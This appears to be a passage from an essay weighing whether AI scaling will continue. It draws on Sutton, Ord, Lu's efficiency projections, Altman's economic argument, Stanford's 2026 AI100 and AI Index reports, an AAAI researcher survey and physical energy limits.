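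Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), which announces a talk about the university's AI100 study, says that AI experts also underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go.

Sutton's lesson and the failed predictions do not guarantee that the current method will keep working. The lesson favours any method that can use more computation, and in a 2025 interview Sutton doubted that language models are a good example, because they rely so heavily on human text. The November 2024 reports that pretraining was yielding less may have been right, and OpenAI then made progress by using compute in another way.

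People also use "wall" for two different claims without separating them. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a note on Gwern's website, suggests that "diminishing returns" should mean results worse than the known power laws predict, because returns have always diminished. By this standard, a developer whose results match the predictions has not seen diminishing returns, but may still be unable to afford the next step.

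The long record of AI scaling is good evidence that no limit is close, but it does not show that there is no limit. As a rough rule, a trend of unknown cause has a 1/(1 + x) chance of lasting at least x times as long again as it already has. Kaplan's power law for compute held over eight orders of magnitude, so by this rule it had an 89% chance of holding for one more, a 50% chance of holding for eight more, and zero chance of holding forever.

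Most researchers who expect scaling to continue do not claim that it will do so indefinitely. Kaplan asked in his 2020 paper with Sharma what determines the model size at which scaling "eventually breaks down". In a podcast interview in late 2024, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he saw no ceiling below human level and was less sure how far above it systems could go. Altman went further in his essay *Three Observations* (February 2025), writing that it appears "you can spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains". But he was describing past experience over many orders of magnitude, and he gave no theoretical reason for the gains to continue.

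### New ways to spend compute

Scaling could also continue after every current method has run out. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, lasted for decades because engineers kept finding new ways to continue it. In the mid-2000s, when they could no longer make single processors much faster, they put several on each chip. AI developers have similarly moved from pretraining to RL, longer thinking and teams of agents.

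In the discussion thread by Tremlett and Ord, Ord accepts that the long-term trend might consist of many S-shaped curves, each taking over as the last one flattens. But he sees no guarantee that the next method will arrive on time.

A method takes the least additional compute to expand while it is new. RL, for example, initially used about 1% as much compute as pretraining. A method that starts at that level and grows tenfold a year matches pretraining in two years, so developers would need a new method about every two years to keep making gains at that pace with little additional compute. Ord expects them to settle on a balance among the existing methods, perhaps 3:1:2 for pretraining, RL and inference. Once those shares are fixed, using ten times as much of each takes ten times the total budget.

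Efficiency can keep progress going even without new methods or larger budgets. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, separates the compute in a scaling law from the energy needed to supply it. If chips, software and algorithms become twice as efficient, the same energy supplies twice the compute. Lu assumes a constant yearly energy budget and an exponent of 0.063 for the loss above the floor. His formula then gives the share of that loss that remains:

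| Efficiency doubles | After 10 years | After 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 86% | 83% |
| Every two years | 75% | 60% |
| Every year | 63% | 41% |
| Every six months | 43% | 18% |

Without efficiency gains, loss barely falls in the second decade. If efficiency doubles regularly, the loss above the floor shrinks by about the same percentage each year, because exponential growth in efficiency offsets the power law's diminishing returns. Lu's exponent is lower than the 0.15 to 0.18 from the Chinchilla fits, and those higher values would make loss fall much faster in every row with doublings. With either exponent, progress continues indefinitely only if efficiency keeps doubling, and nothing in the formula implies that it will.

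### Whether better models pay for the next ones

Altman's essay adds an economic argument. He says that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources put into it, so returns diminish steeply, but that the model's value to society grows faster than exponentially with its intelligence. If so, each generation of models could earn enough to pay for the next.

OpenAI has published charts in which its compute and its revenue both roughly tripled every year. Ord doubts that the growth in compute caused the growth in revenue. Taken literally, the charts imply that revenue rises in exact proportion to compute, an exponent of 1, while the exponent relating loss to compute is about 0.05. He finds it implausible that something as messy as revenue would follow such a neat law, and keep following it while OpenAI moved from pretraining to RL and longer thinking. He thinks it more likely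 that growing revenue determines how much compute the company can buy.

Compute and revenue could each increase the other, since customers pay for better models and companies spend the money on chips. The evidence that compute raises revenue would be stronger if a company greatly increased its compute in one year and its revenue then rose much faster than that of competitors that had not.

### The doubters and the results of 2026

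In February 2026, Ord forecast that the boost scaling gives to AI progress would halve. He uses "scaling" to mean adding chips to get more useful systems, and he is neutral on whether the formal scaling laws will hold. He expected at most a small slowdown in 2026, because RL could still grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

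The results of 2026 therefore don't test the main part of Ord's forecast. Epoch AI's index kept rising at about 14 points a year, and METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Ord had also said that METR's time horizons might keep rising, because that measure doesn't count higher running costs against a model. When asked in the thread what "halve" meant, he said scaling would become perhaps half as big a deal as before, which is hard to measure. If AI research assistants speed up the search for better methods, progress could accelerate even if scaling came to matter less, as he predicts.

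Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early believer in scaling, said in December 2024 that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet. In November 2025 he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that was giving way to a new age of research, though still with very big computers. One of his reasons is that models generalise much worse than people do. Maloney and colleagues compare the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train the language model Chinchilla with perhaps 10 million words for a person. This suggests that current methods are wasteful, but also that better ones could get much more out of the same text and compute.

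Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has long argued that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because text contains too little about the physical world. He favours systems that learn to predict how the world changes. Language models had not stalled by 2026, when swarms of them took on famous mathematical problems, so any prediction of an earlier stall looks wrong. But the narrower doubts of LeCun and Marcus still have some support. Reviewers rejected both papers that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote on open-ended research questions, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

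The AI100 study, which appears every five years, reached a more sceptical conclusion about scaling in November 2026. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the study's 12-person panel thinks high-quality data is running short and compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to be driven by smarter algorithms, smaller models and more reasoning time. The panel also writes that AI "is not yet paying its way", since the benefits do not show up in economic statistics or company returns.

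Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, lists a shift in the frontier towards reasoning and inference compute among the panel's main points. This shift continues scaling in one respect, because reasoning for longer uses more compute. The panel also says that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did.

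The AI Index, another Stanford publication from 2026, describes capability as "accelerating, not plateauing", according to OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report*. One of its examples is SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark on which the best score rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. That example is weak because OpenAI found that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the hardest ones had faulty tests. Both publications can still be right, because capability can rise quickly even as less of the gain comes from pretraining.

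### What a survey of researchers adds

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. In the survey, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence.

The result shows that belief in scaling alone was a minority view among these researchers, but it is only indirect evidence about where scaling stops. General intelligence requires much more capability than usefulness for safety research does, and systems might become unmanageable without reaching it. The phrase "current approaches" is also vague. A respondent might have counted RL on long tasks as a current approach or as a new idea, and the phrase's meaning has shifted as developers have adopted new methods. Academics rarely train frontier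 models, so they know less about the companies' latest results, but they also have less money at stake.

### Physical limits

Physics rules out endless growth in training compute. Today's chips use very roughly a trillionth of a joule per operation, so a training run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, takes about 5 × 10^14 joules. The Earth receives about 5 × 10^24 joules of sunlight a year. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year and chips never improved, a single run would need a full year of that sunlight within about 14 years. Chips a million times as efficient would delay this by less than nine years.

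Growth therefore cannot continue at the present rate for more than a few decades, and money would run out much sooner. But growth could continue at a slower rate, and a ten-billion-fold increase in compute would leave room for far more capable systems than today's.

The human brain also shows that physics does not cap ability at the human level. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or about 2 × 10^10 joules over the first 30 years of life. By the same rough figures, training Grok 4 used more than 20,000 times as much energy. The comparison leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain, and nobody knows how to build a machine that learns as efficiently.
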